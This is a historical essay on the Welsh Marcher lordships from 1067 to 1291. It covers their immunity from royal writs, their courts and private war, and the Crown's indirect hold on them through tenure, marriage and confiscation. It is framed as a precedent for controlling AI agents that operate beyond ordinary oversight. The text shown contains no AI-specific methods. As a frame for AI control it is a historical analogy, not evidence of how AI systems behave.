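# The Welsh Marcher lordships as a precedent for controlling AI agents beyond ordinary oversight

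## The March of Wales and the powers of its lords

The March of Wales was a belt of lordships between the English border counties and the lands of the Welsh princes, with an arm along the south coast of Wales. From the Norman conquest of England until Henry VIII's parliament ended the arrangement in 1536, its lords governed by their own law, and the orders of the king's courts had no force in their lands. How did the English Crown regain control over these lords, and does the answer suggest anything about AI agents acting where instructions do not reach? AI agents are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by taking actions, such as running software or spending money. No published work appears to make this comparison, and each source cited covers only one half of it.

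Both halves of this comparison concern principals and agents. A principal is a person or body that gives a task to someone else, and an agent carries it out on the principal's behalf. For example, a landowner who employs a bailiff to collect rents is a principal, and the bailiff is his agent. The landowner can control the bailiff by giving orders or by stopping his wages, and stopping his wages works even when the bailiff is too far away to take orders. It is harder to say whether a Marcher lord was ever the king's agent in this sense, because historians have disagreed about whether his powers came from the king at all.

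### Between England and the Welsh princes

"March" is an old word for a frontier, related to the German *Mark* and the French *marche*. Domesday Book, William the Conqueror's survey of 1086, already placed the holdings of two of his followers "in the March of Wales", as Mapping Welsh Marches' *Context* notes. The region grew and shrank with the fighting. At its widest it ran from Denbigh in the north-east to Pembroke in the far south-west, according to the encyclopedia entry *Wales, march of*, and its people spoke Welsh, English and French. By 1300 it consisted of some forty lordships, each centred on a castle, according to *The March of Wales, 1067-1300* (Lieberman, 2008).

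Until 1282, the March lay between the English counties to the east, where royal sheriffs and judges applied the common law, and the lands to the west, where Welsh princes ruled under Welsh law. The Marcher lords were subjects of the English king and held their land from him, but they governed it with powers that elsewhere belonged to the king. When Edward I defeated the last independent prince that year, the Crown took over land in the north and west of Wales. The March remained separate, with royal territory on both sides.

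### What a royal writ did in an English county

A royal writ was a short written order from the king's government, most often to a sheriff, the officer who ran a county for the king. Nobody could begin a case in the king's common-law courts without one. According to C. W. Foster's *Introduction* (1920) to a Lincoln Record Society volume of thirteenth-century land settlements, the claimant chose a writ from a range of standard forms, and that choice fixed the procedure for the rest of the case.

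A Herefordshire freeholder whose neighbour had thrown him off his land could go to the chancery, the king's writing office, for a writ of novel disseisin ("recent dispossession"). *Forms of Original Writs in Glanville* gives a translation of the model text from Glanvill, a late twelfth-century law book. In it, the king orders the sheriff to take security from the complainant that he will pursue his claim. The sheriff must then see that any goods taken from the land are returned to it and that the land is left in peace until a named day. Before that day, he has twelve free men of the neighbourhood view the land, writes down their names and summons them before the king's justices. He also makes the alleged wrongdoer, or the wrongdoer's bailiff, find pledges that he will attend. On the day, the sheriff brings the writ and the men who delivered the summonses.

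According to the website Medieval Writings, sheriffs eventually had to bring back the writ, usually before a royal justice, to prove that they had received it and acted on it. The writ was then filed. Creditors also used writs addressed to the sheriff. In the writ of debt reproduced in the Ames Foundation's *The Old Personal Actions*, the king tells the sheriff to command a man to pay the hundred marks he is said to owe, and to summon him to Westminster if he does not.

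The king could also use writs to intervene in the courts that many English lords held for their own tenants. He could order a lord to do justice in a land dispute, and add that the sheriff would do it if the lord did not. Once the lord's court had given judgment, a litigant who thought it unfair could obtain a writ of false judgment. The sheriff then went to the court and had the case recorded, and four of the men who attended that court carried the record to the royal justices.

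### What its absence meant

A writ from the king's chancery depended on a sheriff to carry it out, and the king had no sheriff in a Marcher lordship. Lawyers of the time said that the king's writ "did not run" there. This exclusion of royal writs and officers was the lords' immunity. According to Lieberman (2010), in *The Border Lordships and the English State*, Henry III acknowledged it in 1268, when he declared that the lords had royal power in their lands and that their writ ran there, not his. Davies (1979), in *Kings, Lords and Liberties in the March of Wales, 1066–1272*, pointed out that the king's writ did not run in the greater privileged territories of England either. He thought the lawyers' phrase inadequate because it described only the limits on the king and left out the extent of the lord's power.

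A person wronged in the March had to seek justice from the lord, and a well-organised lordship offered much of the same legal procedure as the king's courts in England. Glamorgan, the large lordship around Cardiff, is the best example. Its lord reserved the trial of novel disseisin and two other standard English actions for himself and his sheriff. A dispossessed freeholder there could bring the same kind of case as one in Herefordshire, using a writ under the lord's seal.

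No higher court could correct a wrong judgment given in a Marcher lordship. The loser had to wait until the lord next sent commissioners to hold general sessions, and then ask them to reverse it. If the commissioners reversed the judgment, the men who had given it paid a penalty, which in Glamorgan was at least a hundred marks (a mark was two-thirds of a pound).

These details come from a memorandum of about 1567, printed in Cardiff Records' *Margam Abbey muniments* (Matthews, 1901). Matthews traced it to Edward Stradling and Anthony Mansel, two local gentlemen who wanted the Crown's lawyers to reject the Earl of Pembroke's claims to Marcher rights. They wrote as advocates, a generation after those rights had largely gone, and their case required Glamorgan to be a single lordship with only subordinate parts. Matthews thought they had overstated this, because an inquiry of 1314 had found that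 each part had "royal liberty by itself". He did accept that Glamorgan as a whole had its own chancery, exchequer and sheriff's court, so their outline of its government is probably sound even where the argument they built on it is not.

The lord's courts offered least to someone whose dispute was with the lord. According to a history of Cowbridge on the online archive Casgliad y Werin Cymru, Richard de Clare, earl of Gloucester and lord of Glamorgan, took the manors of Llanblethian and Talyfan from his tenant Richard Siward in 1245. De Clare had outlawed Siward for an alleged alliance with a Welsh leader, Hywel ap Maredudd. Siward appealed to Henry III, who could do little for him, according to the local-history blog *Exploring the Hidden History of the Vale of Glamorgan* (2017). The blog is a weak source for the appeal, but the loss of the land is well attested. Crouch's *The Last Adventure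 of Richard Siward* also describes how quickly Siward lost his great estates; he was dead by 1248. De Clare accused Siward, owned the court and gained the land, whereas in an English county Siward could have asked for a writ and had royal justices hear the case.

As an exception, the king could step in when a lord grew so oppressive that his tenants appealed to the Crown as a body, according to Skeel's *The Council in the Marches of Wales* (1904). The tenants of Gower, west of Swansea, once made such an appeal. A single victim, such as Siward, did not qualify.

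### The lord's powers

Stradling and Mansel reckoned that Glamorgan measured about twenty-six miles by twenty-two and held nearly a hundred parishes. They described a central district, the "shire fee", and twelve outlying members. Cardiff Castle contained the lord's gaol, the exchequer that received his revenues and stored his records, and the hall where his sheriff held the county court one Monday a month. On the Tuesday the chancellor decided what the memorandum calls matters of conscience, cases that strict law could not settle well. The courts of the members followed over the next week and a half, at Llantwit, Cowbridge, Kenfig, Aberavon, Neath, Llantrisant and Caerphilly. Attendance was a duty of landholding. An inquiry after Joan de Clare's death, excerpted on British History Online, listed the tenants who owed monthly suit at the county court.

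These courts could sentence people to death. The lord even let lesser landowners within Glamorgan hang thieves whom they caught with the stolen goods, provided they did it the same day before sunset. He could also take such powers back, as the last Gilbert de Clare, who died at Bannockburn in 1314, did when he withdrew the trial of land and life from the lords of Coity and Avan because, he alleged, they had sheltered a felon. Stradling and Mansel had good reason to stress the episode, which made the members look subordinate, but it does show a lord exercising a kind of control over his deputies that no king could have exercised over him with a writ.

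The lords also made money from justice. When a lord wanted money, he announced general sessions and summoned all the men of the lordship from their mid-teens to the age of sixty. The inhabitants then paid him to call the sessions off. In Glamorgan they paid a thousand marks over five years, and in return the lord pardoned their outstanding fines, felonies and debts to him. Skeel lists other rights the lords held that in England usually belonged to the king: treasure trove, wrecks, stray animals, the goods of felons, and deodands (objects that had caused a person's death). A lord could also claim the goods of tenants who died without a will.

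A Marcher lord could found towns without asking the king. Richard de Clare gave Cowbridge its first borough charter in March 1254, nine years after he took the surrounding manor from Siward. His successors confirmed the town's privileges in 1358 and 1397 under the seal of their own chancery at Cardiff, as a leaflet on Casgliad y Werin Cymru shows.

The power to wage private war most clearly separated the March from England. A Marcher lord kept castles, raised troops, fought his neighbours and made truces. Skeel observed that in theory the king settled feuds between lords, but in practice the lords settled them by fighting.

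### The lord's duties

In return the lord had to hold his castle against Welsh attack and come in person, with his vassals, when the king called him to war. He made his conquests at his own expense. Skeel points to the quotas of men that the Marcher lords acknowledged they owed in 1277. Her account is therefore more reliable than some local histories, such as *Exploring the Hidden History of the Vale of Glamorgan*, which say the lord of Glamorgan owed no military service at all. She also found that the Marcher lords hardly ever took the king's pay in the Welsh wars, and that they seldom served abroad or in Scotland. In practice they did most of their service close to home, where they had their own lands to defend.

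### March law

The lords' courts applied the law of the March, a body of custom that was never codified and survived partly in memory. It was first officially recognized in Magna Carta, the settlement that rebellious barons forced on King John in 1215. Clause 56, as translated by The Magna Carta Project, required the king to return at once any land, liberties or goods he had taken from Welshmen without the lawful judgment of their peers. If a dispute arose, the claimant's peers were to decide it in the March, using English law for land in England, Welsh law for land in Wales, and "for tenements in the March according to the law of the March". The Welsh owed the king and his men the same treatment.

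So the king acknowledged in writing that a third law existed beside the other two. The clause does not describe that law's contents, and it is uncertain which lands the clause covered. Lieberman (2010), in *The Medieval 'Marches' of Normandy and Wales*, traced the phrase "March of Wales" through the sheriffs' accounts to the exchequer. The phrase first came into regular use for the Shropshire border, after a failed royal campaign in 1165, and around 1200 it still normally meant the borderland, without the conquered lordships of the south. Clause 56 may therefore not have covered Glamorgan or Pembroke, though officials did count the southern lordships as part of the March by the fourteenth century.

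Law also varied within each lordship. When the Clares took direct control of the upland districts of Glamorgan in the thirteenth century, those districts kept separate courts and, it seems, their old Welsh laws, according to British History Online's *The manors of Cardiff district*. March law was distinct from the immunity. Judges could in principle have applied March custom under royal supervision, much as they applied local custom in parts of England. The king was kept out because the judges and the officers who enforced their decisions served the lord.

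### What the king kept

The king's remaining hold on the lords came through land tenure. Each Marcher lord was a tenant-in-chief, meaning he held his land directly from the king, and he did homage for it by formally acknowledging the king as his lord. Under this tenure, if a lord died and left a child as heir, the king had wardship, meaning custody of the land until the heir came of age, and he could arrange the marriage of an heiress. If a lord died with no heir, the land returned to the Crown by escheat. If a lord rebelled, the king could declare his land forfeit, though he might need an army to seize it.

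Kings did use these rights. Davies cites the long periods in the twelfth century when Pembroke and Glamorgan were in royal custody, and the marriages that kings arranged for the heiresses to both. There was also an exception to the lordships' immunity when a Marcher lord died. Skeel notes that the chancery at Westminster then sent a writ to the escheator of the nearest English county, the officer who looked after the king's claims to land, and he held an inquiry into what the dead man had owned. But while a lordship was in the king's hands, its military tenants did not owe him the personal service they had owed their lord, and could pay him money instead.

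Control of church land was more contested. According to Davies, a Marcher lord had no power over the church's lands or affairs. In England, the king normally took custody of a bishop's estates and their income until a new bishop took office. But in Glamorgan the lord at one time held the estates of the bishopric of Llandaff during vacancies, and he was also patron of the main abbeys. The king had custody only where he could establish his claim against the lord.

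All of these rights depended on an event, such as a death, a minority, a rebellion or a vacant see. Between such events, they gave the king little say in how a lord governed. Richard de Clare's life illustrates both situations. *The estates of the Clare Family 1066-1317* (Ward, 1962) records that his father died in 1230, when Richard was eight, and that Richard did not gain possession of his lands until 1243. Two years later, he seized Siward's manors.

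## 1067–1272: conquest by private lords and the refusal of royal writs

### The terms of the conquest

William I left the conquest of Wales to others because he had England to hold down, and Wales was mountainous and offered little plunder. He placed three of his most trusted followers at the easiest ways into Wales: Hugh of Avranches at Chester, Roger of Montgomery at Shrewsbury and William FitzOsbern at Hereford. Skeel thought William expected them to conquer for their own profit, and to find the work so hard that they would not grow dangerous to him.

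Historians used to call these earldoms "palatine", meaning that each earl had the king's own powers within his county. The idea belongs to the thirteenth century, when the king's powers had become clear enough for lawyers to say who else had them. It has some use for Cheshire and Shropshire, where the earls held large unbroken blocks of land, but it fits Herefordshire badly, because the Normans settled that county in much the same way as the rest of England. The earldoms did not last. The king took back Hereford after FitzOsbern's son rebelled in 1075, and Shrewsbury in 1102. Chester came to the Crown in 1237, when its line of earls died out.

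Most of the lordships that lasted began with men who went into Wales to win land for themselves. Robert FitzHamon took Glamorgan and the lower Usk valley, Bernard of Neufmarché took Brecknock (the country around Brecon), and Arnulf of Montgomery, a son of Earl Roger of Montgomery, took Pembroke. These lords kept whatever they could hold and expected to take more. In a mid-twelfth-century charter, Earl Roger of Hereford promised away a tenth of the booty he could take from his enemies. Davies cites the charter in the notes to *Kings, Lords and Liberties in the March of Wales, 1066–1272*, along with royal licences to conquer land from the Welsh, which Henry III was still issuing in 1266.

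The early conquerors had no charters defining their powers, and Skeel gives three reasons. The king could not set limits to land that nobody had yet won. A lord who might lose his conquest the next year had little reason to pay for a charter. And on one legal view, these powers belonged so closely to the Crown that the king could not give them away, so it was better to let the lords use them on their own authority. The last reason sounds like later lawyers' reasoning, but the other two are plausible for the 1090s.

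The king gained a defended frontier that cost him very little, and a place outside England for ambitious barons to fight. In return he gave up the profits of justice in the conquered land and any right to send his officers there. This must have seemed a small concession at the time, since he was giving up the government of places he did not possess. Later kings did no better by invading Wales themselves. Henry II and John both led armies towards Snowdon, but the Welsh drew the heavy cavalry into the mountains, where bad weather and hunger forced it to turn back.

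### The fall of Robert of Bellême

Robert of Bellême, Earl Roger's eldest surviving son, became earl of Shrewsbury in 1098. He held Shropshire, Arundel in Sussex and broad lands in Normandy, and at least once he styled himself earl "by the grace of God". He built castles at Bridgnorth, on the Severn, and at Carreghofa, on the Welsh border. Henry I outlawed him in the summer of 1102 and besieged Bridgnorth, which surrendered after three weeks. Robert lost the earldom, and his brother Arnulf lost Pembroke.

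The chronicler Orderic Vitalis wrote that the king also took the lands of the vassals who stayed with Earl Robert to the end. R. W. Eyton, a Victorian historian of Shropshire, discussed this claim in *Pickthorn* and the following chapter, on Bridgnorth. He found no proof of it in Shropshire, where he thought that at most three large estates changed hands at about that time. Orderic names two Shropshire men who held out with the earl, Roger fitz Corbet and Ulger the huntsman, and both passed estates on to their descendants. Eyton also concluded that the county's knights had been the king's main supporters against their own earl.

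Henry could confiscate Robert's English estates, but that threat had not kept Robert from rebelling. Henry defeated him with an army and the help of Robert's own neighbours. Afterwards, Shropshire had no earl, and the lords along its western edge answered directly to the king. Henry left their smaller lordships in place, and the immunity later developed there. Several of these lordships, including Oswestry, Clun and the Corbet family's Caus, later became part of the March.

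Skeel observed that after the king's victory the Norman advance into north Wales largely stopped, apart from the Mortimer family's conquests along the upper Severn. She blamed geography first, because the coastal route from Chester ran along a narrow strip below mountains that the Welsh held. But she also thought that the Crown now watched the northern barons so jealously that they had no reason to fight. Lords paid for these wars themselves, so they had little to gain from fighting if conquest brought them no power.

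### Where the lords' powers came from

Whether these lords were ever the king's agents depends partly on where their powers came from. The oldest explanation is that the king granted special powers to the barons who guarded the border. By the end of the twelfth century, people were already attributing Cheshire's privileges to "the indulgence of Kings". If the same was true of the March, a lord governed as the king's delegate, and the king could in principle change or end the arrangement. The main difficulty with this explanation is the lack of charters.

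Right of conquest, the explanation that most flattered the lords, does not fully account for their power to govern. It held that a lord owed the king nothing for this power because he had won his land at his own risk and expense. The lords did bear the expense, since they had no royal pay or royal armies, but they still held their land from the king, in Wales as in England. Conquest also does not explain the border lordships of Shropshire. According to Lieberman's *The Medieval ‘Marches’ of Normandy and Wales*, Oswestry, Clun and Caus mainly began as English estates that Roger of Montgomery granted to his followers before 1086.

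In 1956 the historian J. G. Edwards argued that the Marcher lords had inherited their powers from Welsh rulers. A Norman who drove out a Welsh king took over his land and his royal rights, including the right to make war, agree truces and try cases of murder and arson. This explains why a Marcher lord could do things that an English baron could not. On Edwards's view, the lord held his land from the English king, but his powers were those of a Welsh king and the English king had never delegated them to him.

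Some Elizabethan writers thought much the same. Rice Merrick wrote in 1578 that Glamorgan had been a royal lordship before the Normans won it and remained one afterwards. But Davies noticed that the argument seems to appear in the documents only in the later thirteenth century, and then mostly from the king's apologists. It suited Edward I, who held that such powers were royal in origin and who was taking over the lands of a Welsh prince. It is therefore poor evidence of what the first conquerors thought they were doing.

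Davies thought the early lords had not needed a legal source for their powers. They made war on the Welsh and on each other to survive, and nobody yet regarded this as a constitutional privilege. Other frontiers were similar. The bishops of Durham, for example, sometimes made truces with the Scots and claimed a share of the booty. The Marcher lords did not have to justify their position until the thirteenth century, when the king's officials began to reach the edges of the kingdom regularly and to compare the March with the privileged territories inside England. Nobody had challenged this account by the time Lieberman reviewed the debate in 2010.

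In twelfth-century charters, the earls of Gloucester and Hereford sometimes addressed their Welsh tenants separately, but they also sent orders to their barons in England and Wales together, as though the border made no difference to their authority. According to Davies, the king had neither delegated the government of these lands nor reserved it for himself. His lawyers described it as delegated only later, when they wanted to limit it. The lords can fairly be called the king's agents in defending the frontier, since they held their land from him and owed him service there. That description doesn't fit their role in their courts, because no king had set up the courts or told the lords how to run them.

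### How the immunity hardened

In about 1100, a tenant in Brecknock or Berkshire who quarrelled with a neighbour over land would usually have gone to his lord's court. From the 1160s, Henry II's new writs let the Berkshire tenant take many such disputes to the king's judges, while the Brecknock tenant still had only his lord's court. The March began to look unusual because English barons had lost some of their power over tenants, rather than because Marcher lords had gained any.

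Royal clerks began using the name "March" at about the same time, after Henry II's failed campaign of 1165, when Welsh archers and torrential rain stopped his army in the Berwyn mountains. After that, Henry seems to have given up hope of ruling Wales directly. Lieberman takes the clerks' new habit as a possible sign that officials now expected the border to stay where it was.

In 1166 Henry II asked his tenants-in-chief to list the knights on their estates. Walter de Clifford made no return for Clifford, on the Wye west of Hereford. The castle's history website, Clifford Castle, says this was because people considered Clifford part of the March and beyond the reach of the king's writ. This explanation is less certain than the missing return itself, because it may attribute to people in 1166 a doctrine that lawyers stated clearly only later.

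Some lords took land out of an English county by keeping the king's officers away until the county no longer included it. Bredwardine, a few miles down the Wye from Clifford, may be an example. It belonged to a Herefordshire hundred (a subdivision of the county), but its holders were tenants of the lord of Brecknock.

### William de Braose and the sheriff, 1199

William de Braose was lord of Brecknock in the last years of the twelfth century. Nesta de Baskerville sued in the king's court for Bredwardine castle, which she said she had inherited and which Robert de Wastre was keeping from her. The king ordered the sheriff of Hereford to take the castle into royal custody. The sheriff reported that it lay outside his district and that he had not dared to touch it. Braose told the court that "neither King, nor Justiciar, nor Sheriff" had any right to interfere in his liberty. (The justiciar was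 the king's chief minister.) The court adjourned the case, without setting a new date, until it could learn what the king wanted.

Skeel dates Braose's refusal to 1199, but her footnote leads to a financial roll from the eighth and ninth years of Richard I, which would put it in about 1197. The confusion seems to come from a page of *Pickthorn*, where Eyton cites that roll for another Baskerville lawsuit just before he describes this one. For Braose's refusal, Eyton cites a roll of the king's court with an entry dated 8 July 1199, and Davies cites the same page of that roll's printed edition. The hearing therefore took place in the first summer of King John's reign, but the order to the sheriff was earlier and might have come from either John or Richard.

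The sheriff's caution may have had a private reason. *Corfham*, another of Eyton's chapters, shows that Walter de Clifford, son of the man who had made no return in 1166, accounted as sheriff of Herefordshire for the year ending September 1199. If he was already in office when the order came, the king had asked one Marcher lord to intrude on another's liberty, and Clifford would have had good reason to agree that sheriffs had no right to enter it.

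But that summer Clifford also needed the king's help to get Corfham in Shropshire, his family's best English manor. Henry II had given it to Clifford's father, and it had once paid the exchequer £31 a year. Richard I had passed over Clifford, the eldest son, and let a younger brother have it. In August 1199 Clifford obtained a charter for Corfham from John by promising him 300 marks. So the Crown had a hold over a Marcher lord through land in England, even in the year when its sheriff would not enter Bredwardine. Nothing suggests that John used this hold to get the castle seized.

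Braose does not seem to have suffered for his answer. He was travelling with John's household when the king stayed at Bridgnorth in March 1204. In 1206 John granted him Grosmont, Skenfrith and White Castle, three castles near Monmouth.

### John's ruin of Braose

Braose was ruined over a debt to King John. In 1201 John had granted him the lordship of Limerick in Ireland for 5,000 marks, and several years later Braose had paid very little of it. In 1210 John issued a public account of the quarrel, claiming that he had followed the ordinary practice of the exchequer. By his account, he ordered distraint on Braose's goods in England, meaning that officers were to seize them until Braose paid. Braose had already moved the goods, so John sent a bailiff to seize what he had in Wales. John was defending himself, and his reasons for turning against Braose probably went beyond money. Even so, his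 account shows how a lord with land on both sides of the border could obstruct the king's attempts to collect a debt.

Braose gave up his Welsh castles, tried to win them back and then fled to Ireland. John followed with an army in 1210 and took Carrickfergus castle. He imprisoned Braose's wife Matilda and their eldest son, and both starved to death. Braose died in France the next year.

Braose's ruin terrified other barons, but the sheriff still had no authority in Brecknock. John held the lordship himself and used its lord's powers. Walter de Clifford's son, also named Walter, had gone to Ireland with the king and now held four knights' fees in Brecknock (estates that each owed the service of one knight) directly from John. By May 1216, with civil war in England, John wanted the support of Braose's surviving son Reginald and was sending a Walter de Clifford to negotiate with him.

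Reginald recovered much of the inheritance, including the three castles near Monmouth. Hubert de Burgh, who governed England as justiciar while Henry III was a child, wanted those castles and tried to persuade Walter de Lacy, a Marcher lord and sheriff of Herefordshire, to transfer them to him. According to the Henry III Fine Rolls Project's *Fine of the Month* (2010), the historian David Carpenter linked this attempt to the extra time the government gave Lacy to settle his accounts at the exchequer. De Burgh was using a financial favour in England to try to persuade a Marcher lord, when a direct order might have failed.

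In 1240 the lord's court at Brecon recorded a settlement about land in Bredwardine. Davies cites it as an example of Herefordshire land that belonged to the lordship of Brecon. The court was still dealing with land in Bredwardine thirty years after King John ruined the man who had kept the sheriff out.

### Walter de Clifford and the king's messenger, 1250

The younger Walter de Clifford inherited his father's lands in 1221. They included Clifford castle and Cantref Selyf, a Welsh district in Brecknock, but also Corfham and his mother's estates in several English counties. His lands outside the March made him much easier to punish than a lord who held land only within it.

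Henry III first punished Clifford in 1233, for joining a revolt led by Richard Marshal, earl of Pembroke. On 14 August the king ordered the sheriff of Shropshire to seize Corfham, with its castle, corn and stores. He sent similar orders about Clifford's lands to the sheriffs of Kent, Oxfordshire and Lincolnshire. Henry also came to the border himself. On 1 September, at Hay, he gave a safe-conduct to the men who had garrisoned Clifford castle, and he held the castle until the following March. By 16 September Clifford had a safe-conduct to come and discuss peace. The seizures in England and the force on the border together brought him to negotiate, but it is unclear from the dates which mattered more.

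The king learned of Clifford's more famous offence in about January 1250. Matthew Paris, a monk of St Albans who chronicled his own times, reports that Clifford had treated a royal messenger violently and made him eat the king's letters and their seal. Eyton remarked that the size of Henry III's great seal would have made this a hard task, if the story is literally true.

Paris writes in *English History* that Clifford did not dare to stand trial and threw himself on the king's mercy. He narrowly escaped death or the loss of his inheritance. He paid about a thousand marks, which Paris says was all he had or could raise, and went home after others stood surety for him. That was more than twenty times what Corfham had once paid the exchequer in a year.

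In the English translation of Paris, Clifford also "lost his liberty", but he went home without going to prison. In *Corfham*, Eyton took the Latin word *libertatem* to mean Clifford's franchise, the right to hold certain courts and keep the profits. An entry in the royal accounts supports this reading. In 1250 the manor of Corfham owed a penalty of three marks because its court had let two parties settle a case improperly. Such payments normally went to the lord of the manor, but this one went to the king. By 1255 Clifford had the franchise back, and local jurors reported that he had a gallows at Corfham and tried cases of bloodshed.

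The penalties that Eyton could trace all fell in England. Corfham was in Shropshire, and two other debts, which may have been part of the thousand marks, were payable in Buckinghamshire. Eyton reports no loss of courts or land at Clifford or in Cantref Selyf. However, the location of the debts doesn't establish where the money came from, because the exchequer kept its accounts by English county. The rolls would show a debt in an English county even if Clifford had raised the money from his Welsh tenants.

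In *The Making of the Middle March of Wales, 1066-1250*, Brock Holden reads the episode as a sign of fully developed immunity and a defiant assertion that the king's writ did not run in the March. Clifford may well have meant it that way, but Paris does not mention the liberties of the March as a defence. Unlike Braose, who had stated a legal claim before the king's judges and had his case put off, Clifford had assaulted a royal servant, and he asked for mercy once he was before the king.

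Henry III made no general attack on the immunity after 1250. *Politics, policy and power*, a doctoral thesis on the Marcher lords between 1254 and 1272, describes how his sons Edward and Edmund nevertheless became leading Marcher lords, and how the Crown became more involved in the region before, during and after the civil war of the 1260s. Edward set up a county court at Carmarthen and forced neighbouring lords to attend it. But the immunity, which Henry had acknowledged in 1268, still stood when Edward became king in 1272.

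## 1272–1307: Edward I brings the lords before royal courts

### The promise of 1275

Edward I had been a Marcher lord before he became king. At his first general parliament after his coronation, held at Westminster shortly after Easter 1275, he issued the First Statute of Westminster, a long set of laws for the whole realm. Its seventeenth chapter concerned an abuse of distraint, the seizure of goods to force payment of a debt. Private creditors could distrain as well as the king, and some shut a debtor's cattle in a castle and kept them there even after he had offered security. The chapter required the sheriff to take the men of the county and recover the animals. If the holder of the castle still resisted, the king could have the castle pulled down.

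*The Statute of Marlborough* (1267) had already forbidden anyone to drive distrained goods out of the county where he took them. Both rules needed a royal sheriff to enforce them, and the March had none. The 1275 chapter therefore ended with a clause about the March and other places where the king's writ did not run. Under that clause the king, as sovereign lord over all, "shall do right there unto such as will complain" (English text in Bowen, *The Statutes of Wales*, 1908).

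In this clause, Edward accepted that his writ did not run in the March, but promised to act himself, as the lords' lord, if somebody brought him a complaint. A wronged man there still had no standard writ to use and had to persuade the king to intervene in his case. Bowen's table of statutes summarises the clause as "The King's Writ to run in the Marches of Wales", which is nearly the opposite of its meaning.

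In February 1277 servants of Reginald FitzPeter, lord of Blaenllynfi, drove off oxen and cows from a manor of Llanthony Priory. Both the priory and the manor were in Ewyas Lacy, a separate lordship on the Herefordshire border. According to Monastic Wales' *Event detail for site*, Agnes Aubrey claimed that the prior owed her twenty-five sacks of wool, and had offered Reginald a third of it if he distrained the prior's cattle. *Inquisitions Henry III to Edward I* records that the king appointed three commissioners in January 1278 and that two of them held an inquest that March. The priory therefore got a royal inquiry into what one Marcher lord had done inside another's lordship, but only thirteen months after the cattle were taken. A long legal battle followed, and in 1279 the lord of Ewyas seized two more of the priory's manors.

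### New lordships for great men

Edward's wars of 1277 and 1282–1283 destroyed the power of the Welsh princes. In 1284 he issued the Statute of Wales, which gave the lands he kept for himself sheriffs, coroners and county courts on the English pattern but left much of Welsh civil law in force. Dodd, in *Law, Legislation, and Consent in the Plantagenet Empire*, argues that English kings did not think a variety of laws weakened their claim to sovereignty. Kent had its own rules of inheritance, and the bishop of Durham had nearly royal powers. Edward therefore had no principled reason to abolish the law of the March, and his quarrels with its lords were about whether they had to answer to him.

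Edward even enlarged the March. *The king's writ*, in the newsletter medievalrealms, recounts that he gave Bromfield and Yale to John de Warenne, earl of Surrey; Denbigh to Henry de Lacy, earl of Lincoln; and Dyffryn Clwyd to Reginald Grey, the justiciar of Chester. Warenne and Lacy were already among the greatest men in England. None of the three could claim that his ancestors had conquered these lordships without the king's help, because Edward had conquered them and granted them himself.

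They were soon fighting each other. Warenne's heir William, to whom he had passed on Bromfield and Yale, died in a tournament in December 1286, while Edward was in Gascony. Grey seized the lordship and claimed to be acting for the king. Warenne replied that William had held it from his father, so the king had no right to it. The council governing England in Edward's absence called Grey to London in February 1287 and made him give it up. Although Grey held high office under the Crown and had given way to the council, by August he had invaded the lordship with horse and foot, and Warenne was asking the earl of Warwick to help him fight. The council stepped in again and prevented a battle.

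### Gloucester surrenders his lands

Gilbert de Clare, earl of Gloucester and lord of Glamorgan, was the strongest of the lords. He was the son of the Richard de Clare who had ruined Siward. Morris's *The Welsh Wars of Edward I* (1901) reckoned that he owed the king the service of more than 450 knights. In 1281 a member of the Braose family complained to the king's court that Gloucester's bailiff had stopped him on a public road. The earl denied that the court had jurisdiction and refused to answer. According to Krijger's *The power of the edge*, he declared that he held his lordship because his ancestors had conquered it, and owed the king nothing for it. In 1288 he led the barons in refusing a tax until the king returned to England.

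In England, Edward's judges were asking lords by what warrant (*quo warranto*) they held their private courts. Davies noted in *Kings, Lords and Liberties in the March of Wales, 1066–1272* that nobody ever held such an inquiry into the powers of the Marcher lords. Edward instead approached the earl of Gloucester through a marriage. As early as 1283, the two men had agreed that the earl would divorce his wife and marry the king's daughter Joan, but they had to wait years for the pope's permission.

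In April 1290 Gloucester surrendered all his lands in England, Ireland and Wales to the king. He then married Joan, and on 27 May Edward ordered his officials to return the lands. Gloucester and Joan now held them jointly for their lives, after which the lands would pass to the children of the marriage. If there were none, they would go to Joan's heirs, not to Gloucester's as the 1283 terms had provided.

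Morris thought the marriage looked like a bribe but was really a punishment. Even if Gloucester's ancestors had won Glamorgan by conquest, he now held it by a grant from Edward I, on the same terms as his English estates. The grant tied the Marcher lordship itself to the Crown, so the Crown would have had this hold on the earl even if he had owned no property in England.

Edward used the same method with the next earl of Hereford, Humphrey de Bohun, who gave up his lands to the king in 1302 and married another of the king's daughters, Elizabeth. According to an order from that November on British History Online, the surrender meant that one of Hereford's tenants, Gilbert of Dunmow, owed homage directly to the king, and royal officers could seize his property to compel it. Once Gilbert had done homage, the king told the escheator to release anything taken from him.

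### The ban on private war

In 1290 the elder Humphrey de Bohun, father of the man who married Elizabeth, was earl of Hereford and lord of Brecknock. He and Gloucester both claimed a strip of upland between Brecknock and Glamorgan. The quarrel seems to have grown out of a Welsh rising in 1287, when the regent sent Gloucester into Brecknock with soldiers and woodcutters to open roads while Hereford was fighting elsewhere at his own expense. Gloucester later built a stone castle at Morlais, near the disputed land. Each earl grazed large herds on that land, probably to show possession.

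By 1289 they were openly at war, which the custom of the March allowed. But Hereford, the weaker of the two, took his complaint to the king. Edward had returned from Gascony that summer, and in late January 1290 he ordered both earls to stop fighting.

On 3 February Gloucester's men, led by his bailiffs, rode into Brecknock under his banner, killed some of Hereford's men and carried off plunder. Gloucester took a third of the plunder, a lord's usual share in time of war. His men raided again on 5 June, nine days after the king had returned his lands, and a third time in November. Early that month Gloucester had given up his claim to hold the estates of the bishopric of Llandaff whenever there was no bishop.

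Morris read each raid as an act of defiance because each came soon after the king had imposed his will on the earl of Gloucester. The dates fit this reading but do not prove that Gloucester planned the raids. The court that tried him did not need to decide whether he had, since he had accepted the plunder afterwards.

### The lords refuse to swear

Early in 1291 Edward appointed a commission to establish what had happened since the ban. Its members were the bishop of Ely, two judges and William de Valence, the king's uncle and lord of Pembroke. Edward then began to worry that Hereford would drop his complaint or that the earls would settle privately. He told the commissioners to carry on in either case, because the raids had also been an offence against the Crown. He ordered them to take evidence on oath from the great men of the March and to excuse nobody. Morris thought Edward wanted the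 lords to condemn their own custom of private war.

The court opened on 12 March at Ystradfellte, in Brecknock. Hereford came, but Gloucester and his bailiffs did not. The judges adjourned for two days to Llanddew, near Brecon, where Gloucester again failed to appear. They held out the book first to John de Hastings, lord of Abergavenny, and then to the other lords, including Edmund Mortimer, Theobald de Verdun and John Tregoz. They all refused to swear, saying that nobody had ever forced them or their ancestors to take an oath in such a case, and that matters concerning the March had to follow the customs of the March.

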